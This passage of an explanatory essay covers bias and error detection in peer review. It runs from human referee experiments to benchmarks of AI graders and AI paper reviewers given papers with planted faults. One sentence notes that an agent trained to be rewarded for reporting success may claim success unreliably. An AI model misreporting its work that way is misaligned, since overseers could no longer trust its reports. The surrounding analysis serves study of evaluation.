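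### Why real submissions show little or no bias

If reviewers treat null results this badly, journals should publish a smaller share of the null results they receive than of the positive ones. Two large studies of real submissions checked whether they do. *Publication bias in editorial decision making* (2002) followed 745 reports of controlled trials submitted to the medical journal *JAMA* between 1996 and 1999. *Role of Editorial and Peer Review Processes in Publication Bias* (van Lent, Overbeke and Out, 2014) searched the records of the *BMJ* and seven specialist journals and found 472 randomised drug trials among nearly 16,000 manuscripts.

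| | Positive trials published | Negative trials published | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *JAMA*, 1996–1999 | 78 of 383 (20.4%) | 51 of 341 (15.0%) | 1.30 (0.87 to 1.96) |
| Eight journals, 2010–2012 | 60 of 287 (20.9%) | 38 of 185 (20.5%) | 1.00 (0.61 to 1.66) |

"Negative" here mostly means that the main result was not statistically significant, though van Lent and colleagues also used the word for significant results that went against the drug. The odds ratios are adjusted for other differences between the trials, such as their size.

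Neither study found a significant difference, but neither rules out a moderate one. In the *JAMA* study, the confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.87 to 1.96. Since *JAMA* published 15% of its negative trials, that range corresponds to publishing between 13% and 26% of comparable positive trials. The study is therefore compatible with a slight preference for negative trials or a strong preference for positive ones. Both studies' intervals lie well below the odds ratio of 8.9 from the orthopaedics trial. The contrast is sharpest at *The Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery*, where reviewers of the test manuscript showed a gap of 27 points. Van Lent and colleagues cite two studies of real submissions to that journal, and neither found evidence of bias by its editors.

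The main reason why these results can coexist is that authors decide what to submit. Suppose that reviewers are so biased that a negative result halves a trial's chance of acceptance. They accept 40% of strong trials and 10% of weak ones if the results are positive, but only 20% and 5% if the results are negative. Authors learn about this and stop sending in weak negative trials. If a third of the positive submissions are strong and all of the negative ones are, the journal will publish

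- (1/3 × 40%) + (2/3 × 10%) = 20% of the positive trials, and
- 20% of the negative trials.

The records would show no bias, even though every negative trial had only half the chance of publication it deserved. Records can also suggest bias where there is none. Large, careful trials are more likely to detect a real effect, so the positive submissions may be better on average, and a fair journal would then publish more of them.

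Both research teams tried to deal with this by adjusting for the characteristics they could record. Van Lent and colleagues adjusted for sample size, the number of hospitals or other centres involved, industry sponsorship and a few other things. But reviewers read much more than that, and authors know more about their trials than any such list contains. The orthopaedics trial needed no such adjustment, because its two manuscripts differed only in their results and reviewers were randomly assigned to receive one or the other.

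A second reason is that reviewers only advise. Editors reject many papers without sending them out for review (desk rejection) and make the final decision on the rest, so their preferences might cancel out those of the reviewers. *Unpacking P-hacking and Publication Bias*, by Brodeur and colleagues, provides some evidence for this. It analyses submissions to an economics journal and finds that reviewers gave better recommendations to papers with statistically significant results. But editors were more likely to desk-reject papers whose results had only just reached significance, and the whole process had little effect on the overall distribution of results. De Gendre and Salamanca checked the analysis with variations of the same tests and confirmed the pattern in desk rejections and the small overall change.

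Editors at the medical journals don't seem to have offset the reviewers' bias in this way. They desk-rejected 47.0% of the positive trials and 46.5% of the negative ones. Of the trials that went to reviewers, the journals published 60 of 151 positive ones (40%) and 38 of 99 negative ones (38%). Van Lent and colleagues concluded that the bias in the published literature probably arises mainly because authors don't submit their negative results. That may well be true, but it doesn't show that reviewers are fair, because authors who expect unfair treatment have a good reason not to submit.

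### How many errors reviewers find

In the orthopaedics trial, even the more critical group reported fewer than one of the five planted errors on average. This low count alone is not evidence for or against positive-outcome bias, because reviewers usually miss most planted errors. Boudreau describes two experiments from 1998 that measured how many they miss.

Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues invented a trial in which the drug propranolol relieved migraine, and put 10 major and 13 minor errors into the manuscript. Some were glaring, such as having the investigators flip a coin at midnight to decide which treatment patients would receive the next day. Baxt's team sent the manuscript to 262 reviewers of the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* and received 203 reviews, which on average left out 68% of the major errors and 75% of the minor ones. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among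 Peer Reviewers* cites a separate finding from this experiment, that 68% of the reviewers did not realise that the results failed to support the conclusions.

Godlee, Gale and Martyn took an article about cognitive impairment and mortality in older people, which the *BMJ* had recently accepted, and added eight errors with its authors' consent. They tested whether reviewers would find more of the errors if the journal hid the authors' names or asked reviewers to sign their reports. Neither made a detectable difference. About 221 reviewers returned reports, and those in each of the five groups found between 1.7 and 2.1 errors on average. One group did not know it was in a study and did about as well as the others, so the warning that Leopold's team gave its reviewers may not have mattered much.

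*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a larger trial with 607 *BMJ* reviewers, some of whom received training from a workshop or a self-taught course. Each reviewer assessed up to three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper. They found about 2.6 to 3 of the nine major errors on average, depending on the paper.

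| Experiment | Reviews | Errors planted | Average number reported | Share reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baxt and colleagues | 203 | 10 major | 3.2 | 32% |
| | | 13 minor | 3.3 | 25% |
| Godlee and colleagues | about 221 | 8 | 1.7 to 2.1 | 21% to 26% |
| Schroter and colleagues | 418 to 522 per paper | 9 major | 2.6 to 3 | 29% to 33% |
| Emerson and colleagues, no-difference version | about 100 | 5 | 0.85 | 17% |
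| Emerson and colleagues, positive version | about 110 | 5 | 0.41 | 8% |

The shares of errors found in different experiments are not strictly comparable, since some errors are much easier to spot than others. They also probably underestimate what reviewers noticed because, as Boudreau points out, the researchers could count only the errors that people mentioned in their reports. In a letter in Times Higher Education, one reviewer of a *BMJ* test paper with eight planted errors described deciding that it was beyond repair, listing three fatal flaws and offering to go through the rest if the editors wanted. This reviewer would have been counted as finding at most three of the eight errors.

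Something similar may have happened with the migraine paper. Only 15 of the 203 reviewers recommended accepting it, so nearly all of them reached a sensible verdict while leaving most of its errors unmentioned. But we can't tell how much the errors affected that verdict, because nobody reviewed a version without them. Perhaps the reviewers would have rejected a sound trial of propranolol too. Boudreau suggests that the researchers could have varied the number of errors, down to none, and compared the rejection rates, which would have measured the evidence effect. Godlee and colleagues had a suitable clean version, the article as the *BMJ* had accepted it, but they gave all five groups the version with the errors.

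A version without planted errors would also have let the researchers measure the false-alarm rate. A reviewer who objects to every paragraph will find most of the planted errors, and will score very well if the researchers count only those.

A missed error is poor evidence of bias, because the reviewer may have been in a hurry, may not have known enough statistics, or may have stopped listing errors after finding several serious ones. In a large randomised experiment, these causes affect both groups about equally, because they don't depend on which version of the paper a reviewer receives. If one group still reports more of the same errors, as in the orthopaedics trial, the difference must come from the paper's results.

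Inattention makes that difference harder to detect. When reviewers report few errors in either version, the gap between the versions can't be large, and distinguishing it from chance takes many reviewers. The gap in the orthopaedics trial was 0.44 errors. If the number of errors each reviewer reports varies about as much as random counts usually do, the standard error of that gap is 0.11 with 110 reviewers for one version and 100 for the other, which puts the gap about four standard errors from zero. With 13 reviewers per version, as in Mahoney's experiment, the standard error would be 0.31, and the same gap would not have been statistically significant.

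## Koehler's 1993 experiment and the case for letting prior belief count

Mahoney guessed his reviewers' beliefs from the journal they worked for, and he had no reviewers from the other side of the dispute. Koehler (1993) dealt with both problems in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*. In one experiment he gave people beliefs about invented subjects, and in another he surveyed two groups of scientists who openly disagreed. His results also raise the question of whether it is a mistake to rate a study higher because it agrees with what one already believes.

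### Invented issues and a real dispute

Koehler's first experiment had 297 participants, all graduate students in the sciences. According to *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results* (MacCoun, 1998), Koehler instilled weak or strong beliefs about two fictitious issues, then showed the students studies with low-quality or high-quality evidence. The students rated a study more favourably when it agreed with their instilled belief, and more so when that belief was strong. Nobody's career or reputation depended on a fictitious issue, so expectation alone seems to be enough to produce the effect.

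For the second experiment, Koehler wrote to 195 parapsychologists, who study supposed psychic abilities, and 131 scientists from sceptical organisations. *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), a blog post about the survey, gives return rates of 38% and 30%, or about 74 parapsychologists and 39 sceptics. Each read a report of an invented telepathy experiment, in which a "sender" concentrates on a picture and a "receiver" tries to identify it. Koehler varied whether the results supported telepathy. He independently varied the experiment's quality, for example by changing the method of randomisation and how well the experimenters kept the sender and receiver apart. Some parapsychologists received a version without results. The readers answered nine questions on a seven-point scale and added comments.

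Both groups gave higher ratings to reports that agreed with their beliefs, which links the effect to those beliefs in a way that Mahoney's experiment could not. MacCoun notes that the effect was stronger among the sceptics, but the difference was marginally significant (*p* < 0.10), with only about ten sceptics for each version of the report.

Most comments were negative, and the well-designed experiment did not attract significantly fewer negative comments than the badly designed one. Sceptics did criticise the good design less than the bad one, but parapsychologists criticised both equally.

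In *Effect of Belief Bias on the Development of Undergraduate Students' Reasoning*, Kaplan (2009) reports Koehler's explanation that scientists tend to assume a study was properly done when they agree with its findings, and become sceptical only when they don't. Kaplan saw something similar in interviews with ten undergraduates who had taken a statistics course. None mentioned experimental design when they discussed a heart drug or a diet, but they went looking for flaws in a telepathy study. One student thought the receivers in that study should have chosen among 30 targets instead of four. That would have cut the rate of lucky guesses from 25% to about 3%, but the significance test already allows for lucky guesses, so the student had not found a flaw.

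It is unclear whether experience makes researchers less influenced by their expectations. Hermer, Irwin and colleagues (2023), in *How prior and p-value heuristics are used when interpreting data*, showed 623 biology researchers ambiguous scatterplots and changed only the labels. Expectations influenced the most experienced researchers less. But Doebel and Hassani (2023), in *Prior Beliefs about Hypotheses Affect Psychological Scientists' and Undergraduates' Evaluations*, found that beliefs about a hypothesis influenced psychological scientists more than undergraduates. The scientists may have been justified, since they presumably had better grounds for their beliefs.

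### Why a surprising result can be evidence of a flaw

Gerber and Green (1999) give an everyday example in *Misperceptions About Perceptual Bias*. A manager reviews an employee's work over the past year, talks to a dozen of the employee's co-workers and concludes that the employee is doing a bad job. Then one more co-worker says that the employee is very capable. The manager had no prior reason to trust this co-worker less than the others, but it is more likely that this co-worker is a poor judge, or saw an unusually good week, than that all the other evidence was wrong.

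The same reasoning applies to studies, and Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how far it goes. Suppose that 90% of studies are sound, that a sound study gives the expected result 80% of the time, and that a flawed one does so 50% of the time. Then out of 1,000 studies,

- 720 sound and 50 flawed ones give the expected result, so such a study has a 720/770 or 94% chance of being sound, and
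- 180 sound and 50 flawed ones give an unexpected result, so such a study has a 180/230 or 78% chance of being sound.

A reviewer can therefore reasonably trust a study less after an unexpected result, even if its methods section is word for word the same. In general, with *s* again the share of studies that are sound, and *a* and *b* the shares of sound and flawed ones that give the expected result, the two probabilities are

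*sa* / (*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*) and *s*(1 − *a*) / (*s*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *s*)(1 − *b*)).

The value of *a* depends on what the reviewer believes. Suppose a sound study reaches the right conclusion 90% of the time. If the reviewer is 87.5% sure of a hypothesis, the chance that a sound study will support it is 0.875 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.1, or 80%. The following table shows the chance that reviewers with other beliefs should expect.

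| Reviewer's confidence in the hypothesis | Chance that a sound study supports it | Chance that the study is sound, if it supports the hypothesis | Chance that the study is sound, if it opposes the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 94% | 64% |
| 87.5% | 80% | 94% | 78% |
| 62.5% | 60% | 92% | 88% |
| 50% | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| 12.5% | 20% | 78% | 94% |

These figures reproduce the main patterns in Koehler's results. People on opposite sides should trust opposite results, as the parapsychologists and sceptics did, and stronger beliefs should produce a larger gap, as they did among the students. So neither pattern shows that his participants reasoned badly. Koehler also found that agreement affected general judgments of quality more than specific ones. This fits too, because readers can check a specific procedure on the page, but when they judge a study's overall quality they have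 to allow for flaws that the report doesn't reveal.

The defence also allows a smaller gap between ratings of expected and unexpected results when the reviewer has checked the study. If a reviewer has examined a study closely enough to be 99% sure that it is sound, an expected result should raise that confidence to 99.4% and an unexpected one should lower it to 97.5%. A large conclusion effect is therefore harder to justify in a tool-using grader that can rerun an agent's queries than in a referee who has to take the data on trust.

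The defence also assumes that flawed studies give the expected result less often than sound ones. This holds if flaws make results random, but some flaws push results towards the expected answer, as when an analyst tries one method after another until the expected effect appears. If flawed studies gave the expected result 90% of the time, a study with that result would have an 89% chance of being sound, against 95% for a study with an unexpected result. The reviewer should then be more suspicious of the expected result. Likewise, the reviewer should be more suspicious when an agent reports success if its training rewarded it for doing so.

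Pass-or-fail verdicts can differ even more than these probabilities do. MacCoun gives the standard of proof that minimises regret as

*p*\* = *u*(FP) / (*u*(FN) + *u*(FP)),

where *u*(FP) is how much the judge dislikes accepting something false and *u*(FN) how much the judge dislikes rejecting something true. If accepting a flawed study is four times as bad as rejecting a sound one, *p*\* is 80%. The study in the example would then pass with the expected result, at 94%, and fail with the unexpected one, at 78%. MacCoun limits this excuse to categorical verdicts. It can't justify different ratings of how strong the same evidence is.

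### What the defence does not excuse

A prior belief helps a reviewer guess at flaws that are not visible, but it has no bearing on a contradiction in the text. It might justify part of the gap in Mahoney's ratings, but not overlooking the impossible group sizes because the results were welcome. A busy reviewer might reply that it makes sense to search the surprising papers harder, since 22% of them are flawed in the example above, compared with 6% of the others. That explains the oversight, but the error does the same damage in both versions, and the reviewer's job was to find it. The excuse is even weaker for a language model, which can easily read every report in full.

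Another mistake is to count the prior twice. Return to the reviewer who is 87.5% sure of a hypothesis and reads a study that opposes it. The study had a 90% chance of being sound, and a flawed study supports or opposes the hypothesis at random. The chance of an opposing result is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.14 if the hypothesis is true, and 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86 if it is false. The reviewer's confidence in the hypothesis should therefore fall to

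(0.875 × 0.14) / (0.875 × 0.14 + 0.125 × 0.86) = 53%.

This calculation already allows for the chance that the study is flawed. If the reviewer first lowers the study's chance of being sound from 90% to 78% because of its result, and then repeats the calculation with the lower figure, confidence in the hypothesis falls only to 62%, because the reviewer has counted the same belief twice, first against the study and then against its finding.

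MacCoun describes a well-known 1979 experiment in which Lord and colleagues blamed their participants for a mistake of this kind. They gave 24 supporters and 24 opponents of capital punishment two invented studies, one in which the death penalty deterred murder and one in which it did not. The studies used different methods, and half the participants saw the methods swapped. Each side rated the study that agreed with it more highly. Lord and colleagues faulted participants less for these ratings than for then using the studies they had judged this way to become more confident in their original views. Later research has repeatedly confirmed the biased ratings, but the evidence that people really become more extreme is weak because it comes mostly from asking them whether their views have changed.

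A grader that scores an agent's answer for both plausibility and soundness and then adds the scores could count its prior twice, because a surprising conclusion would lose marks on both. Something similar happens when an editor combines several reviews, since each reviewer may have marked the paper down for the same surprise, even without seeing the other reviews.

A prior also can't justify ignoring evidence. In Gerber and Green's model, a person's best estimate moves from *μ* to

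*μ* + (*x* − *μ*) × *σ*₀² / (*σ*₀² + *σ*₁²),

where *x* is the new evidence, *σ*₀² is the uncertainty of the old estimate and *σ*₁² that of the new evidence. Suppose that the manager's dozen co-workers rated the employee 3 out of 10 on average, and the last one gives him 9. If the estimate rests on those ratings alone and all 13 are equally reliable, the fraction is 1/13 and the estimate rises to about 3.5. The manager may call the last opinion unconvincing, but should still move a little towards it. When McDiarmid (2021) compared 1,096 psychologists with a Bayesian model, they changed their beliefs after large replication studies, but by less than the model would have.

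If the new evidence is decisive, the grader's confidence should change a lot. Suppose an agent's final reply relies on one database query, and the experimenter reverses the query's result without changing the reply. A grader with any reasonable prior should be less confident in the altered record than in the original. But a pass-or-fail verdict can hide a real change in confidence. If the evidence reduces the odds that the work is sound from 99:1 to 9.9:1, the probability falls from 99% to 91%, and a lenient grader would pass both versions. Asking for a probability or a score is therefore better.

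A conclusion effect alone usually can't show that a reviewer is at fault unless we know what the reviewer had reason to expect. One exception is a gap too large for any belief to justify. With the figures in the table, even someone certain of the hypothesis should give an opposing study a 64% chance of being sound, so a reviewer who gives it 30% has made a mistake. Another exception is a gap in ratings of something both versions state plainly, such as the precision of an estimate. An evidence effect close to zero is much harder to excuse when the falsified evidence is visible and decisive, and so is a tendency to report the same planted error less often when the conclusion is welcome.

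Asking reviewers to imagine the opposite result can also help separate bias from considered judgment. MacCoun reports that Lord and colleagues removed the gap in ratings in a 1985 experiment by asking people how they would have rated a study if it had found the opposite, while asking them to be unbiased did not work. Participants who thought the gap was justified could have kept it after considering the opposite result, so at least some of it was probably an oversight.

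### How language models weigh evidence against what they already believe

Two benchmarks from 2026 test how language models change their beliefs as evidence arrives. The models judge whether a hypothesis is true, not whether a study is good, so the benchmarks don't measure how a study's conclusion affects a reviewer's judgment of it. But a grader that can't revise its own beliefs properly is unlikely to judge well whether an agent's evidence supports its reply.

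Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026), in *DERELAB*, used made-up names in their problems so that models could not rely on knowledge from their training. A model might be told that a Zibber is a tool and that tools are generally made of titanium, then asked whether the Zibber is made of titanium. It then receives more facts one at a time, including some that defeat the conclusion, such as that the Zibber is an exception to the rule. After each fact, the model answers yes, no or unknown, and a program works out the correct answer from the stated rules. Some of the 900 conversations were about rules with exceptions, and others were about properties that things inherit from their category.

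Sadhu and colleagues looked at cases where a model had just answered yes. They defined the bias gap as the model's accuracy when the next fact supported that answer minus its accuracy when the next fact defeated it. These are the gaps for some of the models they tested.

| Model | Rules with exceptions | Inherited properties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5-mini, with reasoning | 0.67 | 0.00 |
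| Qwen3-32B, without long reasoning | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-32B, with long reasoning | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.09 | 0.25 |

On rules with exceptions, GPT-5.1 gave the correct answer only 3.5% of the time when a new fact meant its earlier "yes" no longer held. The models often recognised that such a fact weakened the hypothesis. GPT-5-mini did so in 95.4% of cases, but then answered the main question correctly in only 20.3%. A grader could fail in the same way, by mentioning a problem in its explanation and passing the work anyway.

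Sadhu and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but the gap could have other causes. A model that always repeats its last answer would get every supporting fact right and every defeating fact wrong. A model that retreats from yes to unknown when the answer is no would also have a large gap, although it has moved in the right direction. GPT-5-mini may have done some of this, since it kept its initial answer in only 2% of the conversations about rules with exceptions where the correct answer changed. The gap also depended on the order of the questions. One version of Gemma 4 had no gap when it answered the main question first, but a gap of 0.26 when it first had to say how the new fact affected the hypothesis.

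Models have more prior knowledge to draw on when the science is real. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, built a benchmark of 96,000 biological hypotheses, such as that a certain drug raises the activity of a certain gene in one type of cancer cell. A model sees up to 16 related experimental results and estimates the probability that the hypothesis is true. In one set of tests, they first asked the model for a probability with no evidence, to measure its prior, and then asked again after each new result.

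Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol ranked true hypotheses above false ones fairly well. But their probabilities were too low on average, and they scored no better overall than a forecaster who always says 50%. A reasonable prior might excuse some of this, since a biologist might expect most such hypotheses to fail, whereas half of those in the benchmark are true by design. When Igoe and colleagues told the models to start from 50%, the probabilities became somewhat more accurate but the ranking got worse.

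The size of each update is a better test, because it can be judged separately from the prior. Igoe and colleagues measured an update by how much it changed the log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), and compared it with how often the hypotheses turned out to be true. They summarised this as a slope, which is 1 if updates are the right size and below 1 if they are too large. Every model's slope was below 1. The smaller model Qwen3-30B-A3B, answering without reasoning, had a slope of 0.13. When it raised its odds tenfold, the actual odds that a hypothesis was true were only about 1.35 times as high as after an update near zero.

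These models overreacted to evidence, while most of those in DERELAB failed to give up an answer when they should have. The results are compatible because the models and tasks were different. A biological result shifts a probability, whereas an exception in DERELAB overturns a conclusion. So it is too simple to say that language models trust their priors too much. On average, the models in the biological test did at least raise their estimates after supporting results and lower them after opposing ones.

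Igoe and colleagues also trained versions of Qwen3 to give accurate probabilities. The version with the best overall scores had a slope of 0.41, so its updates were still far too large. Another version had worse overall scores but a slope of 0.89, close to the ideal. A model can therefore forecast well on average and still give individual pieces of evidence the wrong weight.

Letting a model reason at length before it answers often helps. In DERELAB, it cut Qwen3-32B's bias gap on rules with exceptions from 0.67 to 0.01. In the biological test, it reduced the extra weight Qwen3 gave to the first evidence, and before the special training it also improved the model's forecasts. But GPT-5-mini had a gap of 0.67 even with reasoning, and after the special training, Qwen3 did slightly worse with reasoning than without it.

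## AI paper reviewers given papers with broken logic

No reviewer in the 1998 experiments saw a version without the planted errors. Language models make it easy to compare reviews of both versions, because a model can review the original paper and then the damaged copy with no memory of the first, and can do so for hundreds of papers. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) made this comparison by damaging the reasoning in 133 papers. They found no significant change in the reviews from any of 12 AI reviewers.

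### Breaking a paper's logic

Dycke and Gurevych describe a paper as a hierarchy with four levels. The method produces results, the results support conclusions, and the conclusions support findings, which are the contributions the paper claims. For example, researchers might train a model in a new way (method) and measure its accuracy on a set of maths problems (result). They might then conclude that the training raised accuracy on those problems (conclusion) and claim that it improves mathematical reasoning (finding).

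Let *C*(*f*) be the smallest set of conclusions that supports a finding *f*, and *R*(*c*) the smallest set of results that supports a conclusion *c*. Then

- *f* is sound if every conclusion in *C*(*f*) is sound and together they support *f*
- *c* is sound if every result in *R*(*c*) is sound and together they support *c*
- a result is sound if the method follows good scientific practice and could plausibly have produced it.

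These sets contain only what is needed to support the finding, so breaking any one link makes the finding unsound. A reviewer needs to know the field to judge the method, but can check the other links from the paper alone. Dycke and Gurevych therefore damaged only these links, so that a lack of background knowledge would not explain a reviewer's failure to notice the damage.

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, extracted the hierarchy from each paper, broke a link beneath one of the main findings and rewrote the affected passages. It made up to three damaged versions of each paper, one for each kind of edit.

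| Edit | What it breaks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | The finding goes further than the conclusions | A speech model that beat text-only baselines and earlier speech models now "outperforms all existing models" |
| Conclusion | The conclusion includes something that nobody measured | A training method that raised accuracy by 5% on a set of maths problems is now also credited with a 7% gain |
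| Result | The result no longer supports the conclusion | ChatGPT's consistency score in a table drops from 0.907 to 0.807 |

Other edits to findings turned a correlation into a cause, swapped cause and effect, or deleted a condition.

Another small model, Phi-4, made four copies of each paper, each with a different neutral edit. It switched sentences between the active and passive voice in the first copy, switched between American and British spelling in the second, and added a few spelling and grammar mistakes to the third. In the fourth, it added white space and moved tables and figure captions to the end. In total, there were 391 damaged versions and 540 neutral ones. (Four neutral versions of 133 papers would make 532, so one of the published counts must be slightly off.) Leading conferences on AI and language processing had accepted all the papers, so the originals were presumably sound.

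### Measuring the change in a review

The neutral edits are needed because an AI reviewer may write a very different review after a trivial change to the paper. When Dycke and Gurevych compared reviews of the originals with reviews of the neutral versions, only 27% to 57% of all points raised appeared in both, depending on the reviewer. If they had compared only the originals and the damaged versions, they would have found many differences and could have mistaken them for a response to the faults.

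Nine of the 12 reviewer set-ups used a general-purpose model (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, Phi-4 or one of two DeepSeek models) with either a generic prompt or the conference's own guidelines. The other three were specialised systems. TreeReviewer breaks the review into a tree of questions, while Reviewer2 and DeepReviewer were trained on peer reviews.

Dycke and Gurevych measured three features of each review and subtracted the value for the original paper's review:

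- the number of comments about the paper's research logic, which should rise if the reviewer notices the fault
- the share of the review's statements that are positive, which should fall
- the overall score, which should also fall.

They then tested whether the damaging edits had changed each feature more than the neutral edits had. Testing three features in 12 set-ups gave 36 comparisons. None was significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Before the correction, two had *p* values below 0.05, which is about what chance would produce.

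To rank the reviewers, Dycke and Gurevych calculated an index for each feature,

*z* = |*D* − *N*| / *σ*,

and averaged it over the three. *D* is the average change after damaging edits, *N* is the average change after neutral edits, and *σ* is the standard deviation of the changes after neutral edits. Reviewer2 scored highest, at 0.126, followed by GPT-4.1 with the generic prompt at 0.078. The lowest score was 0.018.

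The index ignores the direction of the change, so chance alone pushes it above zero. With 391 damaged and 540 neutral versions, a reviewer that never noticed a fault would typically score about 0.04 or 0.05 if its reviews varied independently. The 12 set-ups averaged 0.06, only slightly more. Reviewer2's lead probably means little, because the smallest of its three *p* values was 0.145.

Such low scores could also mean that the measures are too crude. The program that sorts comments by topic, for example, might miss one extra complaint in a long review. To check this, Dycke and Gurevych built an artificial reviewer as a positive control, a case where the measures should find an effect. For every version of a paper, it paraphrased GPT-4o-mini's review of the original. For damaged versions, it also added a comment about the planted fault and lowered the score. This artificial reviewer scored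 1.702 on the index, and its reviews changed significantly on all three features. The measures can therefore register when a reviewer detects a fault, which makes the null result for the real reviewers much more convincing.

But the positive control was an easy test. Its reviews of the original and neutral versions had 96% of their points in common, which made *σ* much smaller than it would be for a real reviewer and inflated the index. The control also complained about every fault. Adding the complaint to only a tenth or a fifth of the real reviews would have been more informative, because it would have shown how low the detection rate could go before the measures missed it.

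### How much the null result rules out

A reviewer can detect some faults without its average score changing much. If it notices one fault in ten and lowers the score by one standard deviation each time, its average falls by 0.1 standard deviations. The standard error of the comparison is roughly 0.05 to 0.07 standard deviations, so the experiment would usually miss a drop that small. If the reviewer noticed half the faults and reacted as strongly, its average would fall by 0.5 standard deviations, which the experiment would almost certainly detect. The null result therefore rules out reviewers that often notice these faults and mark the paper down for them, but not reviewers that notice only a few.

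Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026), in *ProReviewer*, later found that AI reviewers do catch some planted faults. They took 115 damaged papers from the same dataset and counted how often a review listed the planted fault among the paper's weaknesses. Three existing reviewing systems, running on a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, listed the fault for 15% to 21% of the papers. Three systems that Fang and colleagues had trained on a much smaller Qwen model did so for 2%, 5% and 17%. Their own system, ProReviewer, did so for 27% with the same small model. It chooses which section to read next and keeps a log of claims it still has to check.

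Mahoney could not tell whether the reviewers who didn't mention his misprint had failed to see it. The log also helps answer this question for ProReviewer. In some of its failures, the fault appeared in the log but not in the final review, so the system had found at least some of the problems it didn't report.

These detection rates could be too high. A reviewer that accuses most papers of overclaiming will often seem to have caught an edit that inflates a claim, even if it would have made the same complaint about the unedited paper. Comparing damaged papers with neutral versions removes this advantage, which may partly explain why Dycke and Gurevych found so little.

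Another possibility is that the edits did too little damage. Three postgraduate researchers checked 92 damaged versions and judged that 90.2% of the edits harmed the paper's soundness. But their agreement was only 0.20 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a yes-or-no question, that means two checkers gave the same answer only about 60% of the time. Some edits were slight, such as inserting the word "significant", which the checkers found ambiguous. The checkers also saw the edits highlighted, so the study doesn't show how many a human reviewer would have found. Still, even if only 70% of the edits did real harm, a reviewer that reliably caught those would have shown a clear effect.

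Some edits may have made papers look better, and this possibility is harder to dismiss. A test of the evidence effect has to falsify the evidence and keep the conclusion, and of the three kinds of edit, only the changes to results do that. The others keep the evidence and often exaggerate what it shows. A reviewer might mark one paper down for an unsupported claim and mark another up for the claim that it "outperforms all existing models", and these reactions would partly cancel out. The main test pools all three kinds of edit, so it can't rule this out. Reporting each kind separately would help, since changes to results usually make a paper less impressive.

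Some reviewers may also never have received the damaged passage. Dycke and Gurevych left out the appendices and cut off the end of any paper that was too long for a model to process well. They suspect this hurt Phi-4's performance in particular.

### Why another study found 40% of errors

Zhang and Abernethy (2025) had earlier reported that GPT-4o-mini found around 40% of the errors in a set of retracted papers. Dycke and Gurevych attribute the difference to the kind of error. A model can detect a mistake in a well-known formula, for example, with little reasoning, because the correct version appears many times in its training data. Detecting that a finding goes beyond the experiments requires comparing passages that may be pages apart and may each look fine on their own.

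This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the two studies also measured different things. Zhang and Abernethy checked whether a review identified a known error, while Dycke and Gurevych checked whether reviews became more critical on average. When Fang and colleagues counted individual detections on the damaged papers, the best system found 27%, and the gap shrank considerably. The rest of the gap may come from harder errors, different prompts, or differences in how strictly each team decided that a comment matched an error.

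### What the models of 2026 find

The models that Dycke and Gurevych tested are now old. GPT-4o-mini dates from July 2024, and Reviewer2 is based on Llama 2, from 2023. Several teams have since planted errors in papers and tested newer models.

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning papers. The errors were in the citations, numbers, mathematics or general argument, and ranged from subtle to blatant. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) used 100 errors in ten psychology papers. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) used 145 errors in 55 conference submissions, but tested only two older models with freely downloadable weights.

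| Test | Planted errors | Worst reviewer found | Best reviewer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zubeldia and colleagues, machine learning | 180 | 2% | 81% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, astrophysics | 177 | 1% | 71% |
| Litvak, psychology | 100 | 30% | 71% |
| Fang and colleagues, AI papers damaged by Dycke and Gurevych | 115 | 2% | 27% |
| Alharbi, AI conference submissions | 145 | 6% | 25% |

The best automated reviewers of 2026 therefore find far more planted errors than the quarter or so that human reviewers reported in earlier experiments, although the errors were different. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored highest in Litvak's test and on the machine-learning papers. Skepthical, which Zubeldia and colleagues built themselves, scored highest on the astrophysics papers. It combines several models with tools that check calculations and read the cited papers. Litvak also mentions a test by Nguyen and colleagues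 (2026) across eight subject areas, in which the best system found 71.6% of the errors. Developers have upgraded their models since these tests, so current systems may do better.

The category that Zubeldia and colleagues call general issues is the closest match to broken logic. It includes typos, but also evidence that doesn't exist, methods that don't fit the results and abstracts that contradict the rest of the paper. The best reviewers found 82% of these errors in astrophysics and 84% in machine learning, which suggests that strong models can now do much of what the reviewers of 2025 could not. But when the existing reviewing systems used the large Qwen model, also from 2026, they found at most 21% of the faults that Dycke and Gurevych had put into papers. Either those faults are harder to spot or the Qwen model is a weaker reviewer than GPT-5.5. Running GPT-5.5 on the same papers would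 show which explanation is right.

The share of errors found depends heavily on the model. When Zubeldia and colleagues gave three leading models the same one-sentence request for a referee report on the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. Two small models trained specifically on reviewing tasks found less than 3%, even in machine learning, the field they were trained to review.

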